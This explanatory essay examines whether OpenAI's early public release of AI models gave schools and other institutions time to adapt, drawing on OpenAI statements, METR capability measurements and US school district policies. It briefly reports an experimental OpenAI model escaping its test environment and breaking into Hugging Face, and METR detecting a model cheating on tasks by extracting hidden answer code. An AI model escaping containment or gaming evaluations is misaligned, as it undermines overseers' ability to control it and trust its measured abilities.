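# Did releasing AI to the public early give schools, courts and other institutions time to adapt?

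## The claim that early release gives society time to adapt

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successive AI models to the public as a developer builds them, and learning from the use of each before releasing the next. OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has defended the practice by arguing that it puts useful tools in people's hands, teaches the company how its models go wrong, and gives society time to adapt. Teachers, judges, editors and personnel departments would have had to do the adapting, so the last claim can be checked by examining what they did after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and when. Adaptation here means a change in an institution's rules, checks or practice that restores a function AI has disrupted, such as an essay's ability to show what a student knows.

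### Language models, hallucination and agents

A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 model, only to make that prediction, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The model has 1.5 billion parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions. To write, it predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. It also learned to summarise, translate and answer questions, because the web contains many examples of people doing those things.

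Next-word prediction also explains the models' best-known fault, hallucination, which means presenting false content as fact. A likely continuation can be false, and nothing in the procedure checks it against the world. GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Hallucination is more serious when the text looks right. A model asked for a court decision that supports a legal point may give the parties, a volume number and a year, all in the correct form, for a case that no court ever heard.

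The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 mostly changed who could use such a model, and how easily. OpenAI had published GPT-2 as files for people who could run code, though an outside developer soon put up a website where anyone could try it. ChatGPT ran on a much stronger model, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. It was free, and people could use it in a browser by typing requests in ordinary words. That version could write a passable school essay, though Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now calls it a "bumbling preview", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

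An AI agent carries out a task of many steps on a computer with little supervision. Software around the model lets it open pages, run programs or fill in forms, and feeds each result back so that the model can choose the next step. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) estimated that within a few years AI had gone from doing software tasks that take a person a few seconds to doing ones that take more than an hour. A chatbot can draft an essay for a student, and an agent could, in principle, also log in to the course and hand it in.

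### GPT-2 and the first attempt to buy time

The history of the claim starts with OpenAI's decision in 2019 not to release the full version of GPT-2. In *Better language models and their implications*, its announcement of 14 February, the company said it would publish only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to generate misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It called this an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could rebuild the model, but believed that holding it back would limit their number at first and give "the AI community more time" to discuss the implications of such systems.

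In May 2019 OpenAI named the approach staged release, which means giving access to a model in steps, by model size or group of users. OpenAI said the purpose was to give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications for society and evaluate the effects of each step. MIT Technology Review put the February version at 8% of the full model's size and the May version at roughly a quarter. OpenAI shared the larger versions privately with selected research and security partners. It published a version about half the size of the full model in August and the full model in November, nine months after the first announcement.

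Researchers did learn more about GPT-2 during the wait. A Cornell University team found that 72% of one group of readers judged its news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. The full model later scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the August version 6.72. The small gap made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school of international studies, showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda.

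The most important finding for schools was about detecting AI-written text. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, judged this too weak to rely on alone, and expected detection to get harder as models grew. In August it had said that a working detector would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. These warnings were available three years before ChatGPT to anyone who later hoped to police essays with software.

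By November 2019 OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The staged release therefore provided some time, but the people who used it were researchers, many of them already working on synthetic text. The GPT-2 release could not show what a school board or a court would do with nine months' notice.

### From holding back to handing over

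*Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's launch, extended the claim to institutions in general. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. "A gradual transition gives people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening," it wrote. They would also have time to experience the good and bad effects themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place, all "while the stakes are relatively low".

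In 2019 OpenAI gave society time by holding back GPT-2, but in 2023 it proposed to do so by releasing models, on the view that people adjust to a technology by living with it. The post added that OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, and that slowing down late in the process might itself be important to give society enough time to adapt.

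OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, uses the phrase "give society time to adapt" almost word for word. The claim there rests on a theory of how AI develops. If AGI arrived in one sudden jump, OpenAI reasoned, the only useful preparation would be to practise for that moment by treating today's weak systems with "outsized caution". If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment helps safety. OpenAI said it had moved from the sudden view to the continuous one, and gave its handling of GPT-2 as an example of the older thinking.

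Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and co-written both the February 2019 announcement and the May update, objected to the new account (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He wrote that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, since OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said that belief in a sudden AGI had motivated "none of" the caution. His larger worry was that the new account made concerns look alarmist, so that a company would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it did anything except "keep shipping".

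The documents of 2019 favour Brundage on the history. In its February post, OpenAI gave fake news, impersonation and spam as its reasons for withholding the model, and did not cite AGI. OpenAI may also have conceded a little. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted the passage as saying that OpenAI "didn't release the model", but the company's page now has "initially didn't release the model". That is consistent with an edit after publication, though the quotation alone cannot prove one. Altman has since partly agreed with Brundage. In 2026 he called the worry over GPT-2 "misplaced" but, in the same sentence, credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

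The dispute matters because it is about what "iterative" requires of a developer. In Brundage's version, the developer applies what it learned from each release before making the next. In the 2025 version, the developer learns mostly from public use. Both might give society time to adapt, but only Brundage's provides for holding a release back. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* adds that the newer view suits the company's commercial strategy, which is a reason to check the claim but not to think it false.

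### What developers said in 2026

In April, Altman (2026) restated the doctrine in *Our principles*, writing that society needs to contend with, understand and integrate each successive level of AI capability, and that this "requires time". In June, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They wanted an international organisation that could, among other things, slow the most advanced development when needed so that "societal resilience" could keep pace. By resilience they meant the organisations and systems with which a society absorbs disruption, such as the seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests that came with the car. They did not say how long societies took to build these, which is what a reader would most need to know to judge a claim about time.

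In July, after an experimental OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, Altman told a podcast that developers might have to pace their work to allow "enough time for society to harden", according to Samaa TV's *Sam Altman says AI progress may need to slow for public safety*. In September Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman agreed with him. Altman wrote that older safety frameworks had concentrated on deploying finished models and that attention now had to shift to how laboratories develop them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. This is a problem for the claim that early release gives society time to adapt, because a gradual release schedule gives the outside world little notice if a model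 can do damage before anyone releases it.

On 30 November 2026, ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, Altman called for limits on how smart AI may become relative to people. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei asked for a "speed limit" on the same day and said Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Early that month, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* relayed a *Washington Post* finding that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had continued to release advanced models despite the calls to slow down. OpenAI still held that release gives society time, but it was also saying, more loudly than in 2023, that society might need more time than release provides.

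### Four premises

Put as an argument, the claim needs four things to be true:

1. Weaker models show the problems that stronger ones will cause.
2. Institutions notice those problems.
3. Institutions change their rules and practice in time.
4. The harm done meanwhile is small and reversible.

Problems carry over from weak models to strong ones if a fault seen early returns in a form that the early remedy still handles. A new kind of failure would count against this, as would a remedy that fails on the next model. OpenAI itself calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive". Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and differ only slightly, and he doubted that OpenAI's releases always would be. A case from July 2026 gives mixed evidence. In *Safety and alignment in an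 era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described failures in a long-running model that its existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and said the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. But OpenAI found these failures during limited internal use, so the case is good evidence for learning from use and much weaker evidence that the public has to be the one using the model.

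Whether institutions notice is easier to check, since they leave dated documents. A prompt official statement describing what current models can do would support the premise. Long silence would count against it, as would a statement made only in response to a scandal, or one about what models could do two releases earlier. In November 2025, OpenAI called the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do "immense". That is some evidence against the premise, since three years of public access had evidently not shown most people what the technology could do.

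Judging whether institutions adapted in time requires a deadline, and OpenAI's statements do not include one. A reasonable test is whether a rule is in force and followed while it still fits the models in use. A university that finishes its chatbot policy just as students start using AI agents has responded, but late. How to measure such lags is a separate question, as is whether early release also speeds up competition between developers, which would use up some of the time it was meant to provide.

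OpenAI's account of the fourth premise, about harm, has changed the most. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) judged the risks of that year's systems "commensurate with other Internet technologies". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, took the opposite view in Nolan's report, calling the approach "reckless experimenting on the public". By October 2026 Altman was arguing that the world should accept "some bad things" because people will do far more good than bad with the technology, as The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says AI benefits warrant accepting some risks* reported. Sunil (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*, added that Altman draws the line at catastrophe and loss of control. Arguing that the benefits justify a harm is different from arguing that the harm is small. For the premise as OpenAI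 first put it, the useful evidence is whether somebody can undo the damage. A teacher can mark an essay again, but a student who leaves university after a false accusation of cheating may never come back.

Even if all four hold, early release might not deserve the credit. That depends on what would have happened if the models had come out later or to fewer people. Schools and courts might have prepared just as well from demonstrations and limited access of the kind OpenAI gave its research partners in 2019. Or they might have done nothing until students and lawyers forced them to act.

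### Main releases, 2022 to 2026

These are the dates that matter most for timing what institutions did.

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, free to the public.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4, a markedly stronger model, to paying ChatGPT subscribers.
- **13 May 2024:** OpenAI releases GPT-4o and begins to offer it, within limits, to free users.
- **12 September 2024:** OpenAI releases a preview of o1, which works through a problem in a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.
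- **17 July 2025:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent, which operates a web browser and other tools for paying subscribers.
- **7 August 2025:** OpenAI releases GPT-5 to all ChatGPT users, free ones included.
- **By July 2026:** Anthropic has released Mythos, and Chinese developers have released several strong open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

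## How to measure whether adaptation keeps pace

To check whether a rule came in time, a researcher needs to know how long the institution took to get people to follow it and how long the rule kept working. Both periods can be measured if there is dated evidence of when they began and ended.

### Three lags and an expiry date

An institution's delay has three parts. Recognition lag is the time from the day the public can use a capability to the institution's first official acknowledgement of it. Rule lag is the time from that acknowledgement to the day a rule takes effect. Compliance lag is the time from that day until people follow the rule in practice. The total lag, L, is their sum:

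L = recognition lag + rule lag + compliance lag

Let T be the time, counted from the same first day, until AI capability has changed enough to make the rule ineffective. Adaptation keeps pace if L is shorter than T, and the rule then works for a period of T − L. If L is longer, the rule is out of date before people follow it.

A hypothetical university writes to its staff about ChatGPT three months after the release of 30 November 2022. Its policy takes effect six months later, and most departments apply it after another twelve months, so L is 21 months. The policy assumes that students copy text out of a chatbot, so it fails once an AI agent can log in to a course and do the work. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, which makes T about 31 and a half months. Most departments therefore apply a working policy for ten and a half months, a third of T. If agents had come in half the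 time, the policy would have failed about five months before most departments applied it.

The dates are harder to establish in real cases. An acknowledgement should come from a body with the power to make the rule, since a worried email from one lecturer does not commit the institution. Compliance is the hardest date to fix, because some people never comply and few institutions count those who do. The sensible convention is to use the first good evidence that most people under the rule follow it. Where there is no such evidence, or no rule yet, the lag counts as ongoing and L can be given only as a minimum. Similarly, T is unknown until something defeats the rule.

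The lags can also overlap. A teacher may move an essay into the classroom in the first week, long before the university has a policy, which is real adaptation, though only by one teacher. A short L does not prove success. A school could ban chatbots within days and everyone could obey on school computers, while teachers still could not tell from homework what pupils know.

### Why some rules last longer than others

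T depends on the models and on what the rule relies on. Advice to look for odd wording in an essay relies on a habit of current models, and a student can defeat it right away by asking for a plainer style. Advice to look for hands with six fingers relied on a fault in the image generators of 2022 and 2023. Developers wanted to fix that fault anyway because their customers disliked it, so the advice was bound to stop working.

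The rule "check what you sign" depends on a person being responsible for the text. A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for it, no matter who or what drafted it. If next year's model produces fewer made-up cases, the duty will still apply and will be easier to meet. The estimates of T in this table are rough judgements, meant only to show the spread.

| Rule | What it relies on | What would defeat it | Likely T |
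|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust essays with stock chatbot phrases | A habit of current models | A request for another style | Days to months |
| Distrust photographs with malformed hands | A fault in image generators | A better generator | A year or two |
| Do not use a named chatbot | One product's popularity | A rival product | Months |
| Sit the examination in a supervised room | Staff who can see devices | Devices that staff cannot see | Years |
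| Check every source in what you sign | A person who answers for the text | Work too long or difficult for that person to check | Many years |

A duty can have a long T and still be ineffective. Students had to hand in their own work long before ChatGPT, which did not change the wording of that duty but made breaches much harder to prove. Invented court cases are easier to detect, because anyone with a legal database can search for them. So a duty stays effective only if someone can check compliance by a method that does not depend on the faults of current models. The person who signs the work must also be able to check it, which becomes harder to assume as models take on work that would take an expert days.

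### Theories of technology outrunning rules

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that early in a technology's life, society can easily change its course but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people have built their habits and businesses around the technology, and change is slow and expensive. This predicts that an early rule in a school or court will probably address the wrong fault and have a short T, while a late one will run into settled habits and have a long compliance lag.

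Early release is an attempt to escape the Collingridge dilemma, since it reveals the harms while the models are still weak. But it also lets habits form. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, which favours provisional guidance with a review date over a permanent rule.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, named the mismatch between technology and law the "pacing problem". He argues that technology speeds up while legislatures stall, regulators get bogged down in procedure and courts proceed slowly, leaving some problems under obsolete rules and others under none. If he is right, rule lag should make up most of L and be longest in bodies that must consult widely before they act. A journal or an employer can change its own terms quickly, so its rule lag should be shorter than a court system's. Marchant and Carter (2011), in *Principles-Based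 Regulation and Emerging Technology*, discussed regulation by broad principle, which is also relevant to T because a principle can outlast the technology that prompted it.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of adaptation to AI in particular. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it has spread. An institution can make harmful use harder or more costly (avoidance), stop the use from causing its first harm (defence), or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). For a court that receives filings citing invented cases, a credible threat of fines is avoidance, having a clerk look up every citation is defence, and reopening a decision that relied on a false one is remedy.

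Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies and assesses a risk, identifies and assesses possible responses, puts some of them into practice, and measures whether they work. The lags match these steps fairly well. Recognition lag covers assessing the risk, rule lag covers choosing a response, and compliance lag covers implementing it. No lag corresponds to the final measurement, but an institution that skips it will not find out that T has run out.

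They call the capacity to keep this cycle going "resilience", and they do not assume that awareness is enough to produce it. Society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the dangers. They warn that AI development may create problems faster than society can put solutions in place, which is worst where the damage is irreversible. They expect institutions with money, staff and a way to monitor results to complete the cycle, but others may stall even after they have seen the problem.

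Bernardi and colleagues also recommend that companies use staged release to give society more time to adapt. Their argument is narrower than OpenAI's argument for releasing each model to the public. Much of the early information Bernardi and colleagues want could come from tests before release or reports on planned training, without any public use.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, centred her 2025 argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* on the delay before a new AI capability becomes widely available. She explained that training the best model costs more each year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. Within a couple of years, she wrote, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop. A permanent ban on a dangerous capability would therefore have to reach more and more people.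 The nuclear comparison fails for the same reason. Nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

Toner proposed using the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what is coming. Developers can lengthen it by delaying open release, and researchers by forecasting capabilities earlier. She was writing about hackers and makers of biological weapons, but the idea also applies to schools and courts. If an institution needs time L to adapt and starts work on the first day of a buffer of length B, people are exposed without protection for only L − B. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for nine months, which created such a buffer, though few institutions outside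 research used it. When a company releases a new model to the public on the day of the announcement, B is zero and people are exposed without protection for all of L.

Toner's theory predicts that institutions will do well if somebody warns them before general release and they treat the warning as urgent. She did not promise that this would be enough, because a buffer could be too short or a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation more dangerous. She was also pessimistic about how society would fare if several threats came within a few years.

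Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think institutions generally have more time. UMass Amherst's notice for a talk on their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", titled *AI as Normal Technology with Arvind Narayanan*, summarizes its argument as being that the impacts of advanced AI, "even if transformative, will unfold slowly". The essay separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars review new work, gives the example of law firms. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting firms to adopt the tool en masse is diffusion, which takes by far the longest. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, put adaptation last, after products and early adoption.

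On this view, a rule expires only when people in the institution use a capability that defeats it. That may be years after a laboratory demonstrates the capability, so a long L may do little harm. The prediction is strongest where the institution itself must buy the technology, train staff and accept liability. It is weaker for pupils and for litigants without lawyers, who need only a browser. Pupils brought ChatGPT into schools that did not have to buy it.

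A two-year lag in rules would be a failure to keep up under Marchant's theory, but might be ordinary caution under Narayanan and Kapoor's. Choosing between these readings in a given case requires knowing how far AI use spread during those two years and what damage it did.

### A worked example with METR's time horizon

Estimating how fast T might run out requires a measure of AI capability. The best known is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert.

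METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the last step, which is to fit a curve linking a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

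p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not work for two hours; it usually finishes much sooner than a person would. Nor does it complete exactly half of all two-hour tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

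METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026. Sixteen hours is about 274 times 3.5 minutes, so the horizon doubled slightly more than eight times in three years, or about once every four and a half months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, which makes nearly eleven doublings since the start of the ChatGPT era.

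Over roughly the same three years, US federal judges studied a rule for AI evidence without adopting one. Whether that was too slow depends on the rule. Let k be the number of doublings a rule can survive and d the time that one doubling takes. Then

T = k × d

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. At that rate, a rule that survives four doublings lasts 28 months, so the imaginary university, with its 21-month lag, can use it for seven months. If the doubling time is four and a half months, the same rule lasts 18 months and expires three months before the university has it in place.

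A rule from the judges with a k of four would likewise have gone out of date halfway through their deliberations. A rule that required a party to show that its method was reliable might survive all eight doublings, and then the delay would affect only the cases decided in the meantime. The 274-fold increase alone therefore doesn't show that the judges were too slow.

### How far the example can be trusted

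METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and none of them measures how well a model forges a recording or writes an essay. A model with a horizon of 30 seconds could already write a passable school essay in 2022, so for homework the damaging change came at the bottom of METR's chart. The later rise matters more for agents that could complete a whole online course. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other work, including self-driving and computer use, with less robust data, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. The value of k for a rule on essays or forgery therefore has to come from its own field, for example from the date when a new model first gets past the check.

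The 16 hours is also only a lower bound, since METR considers estimates above that length unreliable with the tasks it had. Too few tasks were hard enough to show where the strongest models fail. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, described the benchmark as nearly saturated and did not take the 12 hours literally. But she thought her January forecast of a roughly 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 was much too conservative.

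The two ends of the comparison come from different editions of the data. The GPT-4 figure is from METR's January 2026 table, and METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting that March, before it added Mythos Preview. METR says the correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, which is about a third of one doubling and hardly changes the result. The January table already reflected an earlier revision, in which METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put growth on the revised figures at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. But Lee thought the latest acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

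Newer measurements have not settled the question. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the team added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

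That weakness may give some institutions more time to adapt than the chart suggests, because grading an argument or weighing a witness's testimony also takes judgement. Ramez Naam argued more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that projections from METR's data greatly overstate how long a research task AI can handle in real work. He relied on figures companies had published about their own staff.

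OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes some of those figures. It estimates that, as of October 2026, OpenAI's agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is far below what a 16-hour horizon would suggest, though the models and tasks were different. But the rate had doubled from 23% in March, in a third of the time the imaginary university needed to get its policy followed.

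## How school systems wrote rules on AI

New York City, which runs the largest school system in the United States, blocked ChatGPT about a month after OpenAI released it. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* reported that the education department confirmed the block on 3 January 2023, citing "negative impacts on student learning" and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the chatbot's answers. Government Technology's *New York City Department of Education Bans ChatGPT* reported that a spokeswoman, Jenna Lyle, dated the decision to December and said schools had asked for it. The department therefore took a month at most to recognize the issue and almost no time after that to make a rule.

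The block kept pupils off one website, and only on school devices and networks. They could still open it on a phone or at home, where they did their homework. Schools that wanted to study the chatbot could ask for access. Adam Stevens, a history teacher in Brooklyn, told Chalkbeat that blocking was counterproductive and that teachers should set work worth doing instead of formulaic essays written for rubric points. Los Angeles had also blocked ChatGPT in December, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland followed (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

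### New York's three changes of course

The ban lasted less than five months. On 18 May 2023 David Banks, the city's schools chancellor, announced that his department would embrace the technology. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, he defended the initial caution as justified but wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what AI could do for pupils and teachers, and that pupils would work in a world where they had to understand it. He also played down the ban, writing that ChatGPT had merely joined YouTube and Netflix on a list of sites that schools had to ask to unblock. Since January his staff had talked to technology companies and to the city's teachers, some of whom were already using chatbots in class. At one middle school in Queens, pupils put questions to ChatGPT and then researched whether its answers were right. Banks promised teachers a toolkit and a shared collection of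 examples, but he offered no rule on homework, the issue that had first alarmed them.

New York City announced an AI Policy Lab in October 2023 to guide its approach (Klein, 2023, *180 Degree Turn*). Its school system issued system-wide guidance on 24 March 2026, almost 40 months after ChatGPT's release. New York City Public Schools (2026) called the guidance a "first iteration" and said that drafting had taken a year, so drafting began nearly two years after Banks's reversal. The guidance used a traffic-light system to sort uses of AI by risk. Staff could use AI to brainstorm or format documents, but not to grade, counsel pupils or monitor their behaviour. Almost all pupil use fell under the yellow light, which left the decision to each teacher.

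Parents objected fiercely during the 45 days the city allowed for comment. In June the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark" and put it on hold, and over the summer he paused software purchases. On 2 September, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026) instead set out a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils from the age of two through 8th grade, when they are about 13. It covers nearly 600,000 children, two thirds of the system's pupils. Pupils with disabilities, pupils still learning English and those on career courses such as computer science can get exceptions. At most 50,000 high school pupils may join supervised trials, under limits such as 15 minutes a week with a reading tool called Quill. All high school pupils get two 45-minute lessons a year on what AI is and how it goes wrong.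 Teachers may still plan lessons with AI.

The city's 2026 moratorium is broader than its 2023 block, which covered a single site. It applies to every pupil-facing generative tool, including tutoring software that companies sell to schools. It expires after a year, and a panel of parents, pupils, staff and outside experts will recommend what should follow. This is close to what Collingridge advised for decisions made in ignorance. But the city took 45 months to reach this policy, and the moratorium governs only what pupils do in school.

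### A rule that its own board did not know about

Los Angeles, the second-largest district, announced a moratorium on the same day, and the case shows that a rule can be poorly communicated even within a district's leadership. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reported that senior administrators had imposed it on their own authority, in the spirit of a June vote to limit screen time. Members of the elected school board learned of it at a committee meeting, as did parents who had come to demand a moratorium. One board member, Kelly Gonez, had thought that the previous year's policy still applied, which allowed older pupils to use AI after lessons in digital literacy.

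Enforcing it was harder. In November, parents showed the committee that some pupils could still open applications the district was supposed to have blocked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD blocks Google AI, despite tech giant's move to pressure schools* (2026). Pupils could also read the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, which Google had said it would not let schools switch off. Within a day or two of the meeting, the district had blocked the summaries with another company's filter, but board member Nick Melvoin did not know whether the fix would last "a day, a week or indefinitely".

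Schools can block an AI tool that has its own website, but once a search engine includes AI, they have to block part of a page and keep doing so as the page changes. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, suggested that turning off generative AI across a district may be impossible. The Los Angeles moratorium doesn't cover pupils' own devices. According to FOX 5 DC's *Frederick County School Board votes to ban AI use*, the board in Frederick County, Maryland, voted 6–1 to ban pupils in every grade from using AI only weeks after the district had begun a trial of Google's Gemini chatbot, and officials were still working out how to enforce the ban.

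### Waiting for the level above

American states set the framework for public schools, and thousands of local districts run them. In the winter of 2023–24, researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, interviewed 11 district leaders, none of whom had yet received any help with AI from a state education department (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms*). Ballotpedia's *AI guidance issued by state departments of education* counted 27 states with published guidance by August 2025. *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem* (Langreo, 2026) put the number at 36, including Puerto Rico, by May 2026. These figures come from different trackers and depend on what each accepts as guidance. In a 2025 survey of state technology officials, only 40% said their state had any guidance.

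Most of these documents are advice. "There's nothing binding about them," Christopher Doss of RAND said in Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds*. Laws that bind districts came later and are spreading quickly. Education Week (2025) found that in October 2025 only Tennessee and Ohio required districts to have comprehensive AI policies. By May 2026, at least seven states required a policy of some kind.

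Ohio's 2025 law is the clearest on timing. It gave the state education department until the end of that year to write a model policy, and every district until 1 July 2026, 43 months after ChatGPT appeared, to adopt a policy. Kiowa County Press' *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble* lists the topics the model recommends that districts address, which include use by pupils and staff, privacy, contracts with vendors and the assessment of pupils. Route Fifty described Ohio as reportedly the first state with such a requirement, but Education Commission of the States (2026) lists a Tennessee law from 2024. A district can meet Ohio's deadline by copying the model policy, even if no teacher has read it.

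A 2025 Illinois law required the state board of education to publish AI guidance by 1 July 2026. In May 2026, Streator Township High School still had no formal rules. Nick McGurk, an assistant principal, told Langreo that the school was waiting for the state, and perhaps the federal government, to avoid writing a policy and then having to redo it. Ray Yanek, who teaches English there, feared that teachers would fall too far behind to catch up. The state's guidance came out on 9 July and runs to 409 pages, according to Playlab, which makes AI software for schools. McGurk's caution was reasonable, but if every level waits for the one above, the delays add up instead of overlapping, and the school starts last.

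Under a 2026 Oklahoma law, schools may not use AI as the main basis for serious decisions such as grading, discipline or holding a pupil back, and districts must tell families which AI tools pupils use and let them opt out. Every district must have a policy by the next school year. The state education department then issued a model policy and recommended that districts adopt a scale showing how much AI each assignment allows, with pupils citing any AI they use and linking to the conversation. KGOU's *Building the airplane while it's flying* (2026) found that two early districts had taken very different approaches. Epic Charter Schools, which teaches online, encourages pupils to use AI for brainstorming and grammar but not for research. Owasso Public Schools, which had offered Gemini from eighth grade up, extended it down to third grade, where pupils are eight or nine.

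The state settled who decides about grades and data but left teachers to decide, for each assignment, what counts as cheating. Owasso gave eight-year-olds access to Gemini in the same autumn that New York barred them from using it. After four years of public access to AI, American schools had plenty of experience but did not agree on what to do with it.

In other countries, national governments acted first. England's Department for Education published a statement on generative AI in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, but left schools to set their own rules for pupils. China's education ministry issued national guidelines in May 2025 that vary by age. Primary pupils may not use open-ended text generators on their own, and older pupils have more freedom. South Korea's government began by introducing AI-powered textbooks in classrooms in March 2025. In August the National Assembly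 stripped them of their status as official textbooks, which left schools free not to use them.

A ministry can shorten the wait between levels of the school system, as England's did, but a national decision made quickly can also fail quickly. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, surveyed more than 450 schools and universities in May 2023 and found that fewer than one in ten had a policy or formal guidance on generative AI.

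### What reached the classroom

RAND has asked American school districts the same question more than once, so its surveys are the best guide to the pace of change. Between October and December 2023, Diliberti and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 231 districts and found that 23% had trained teachers in the use of generative AI such as ChatGPT. Only 5% had adopted a policy on pupils' use. Another 31% were writing one, 17% thought their existing rules on computer use covered it, and 47% had neither a policy nor plans for one.

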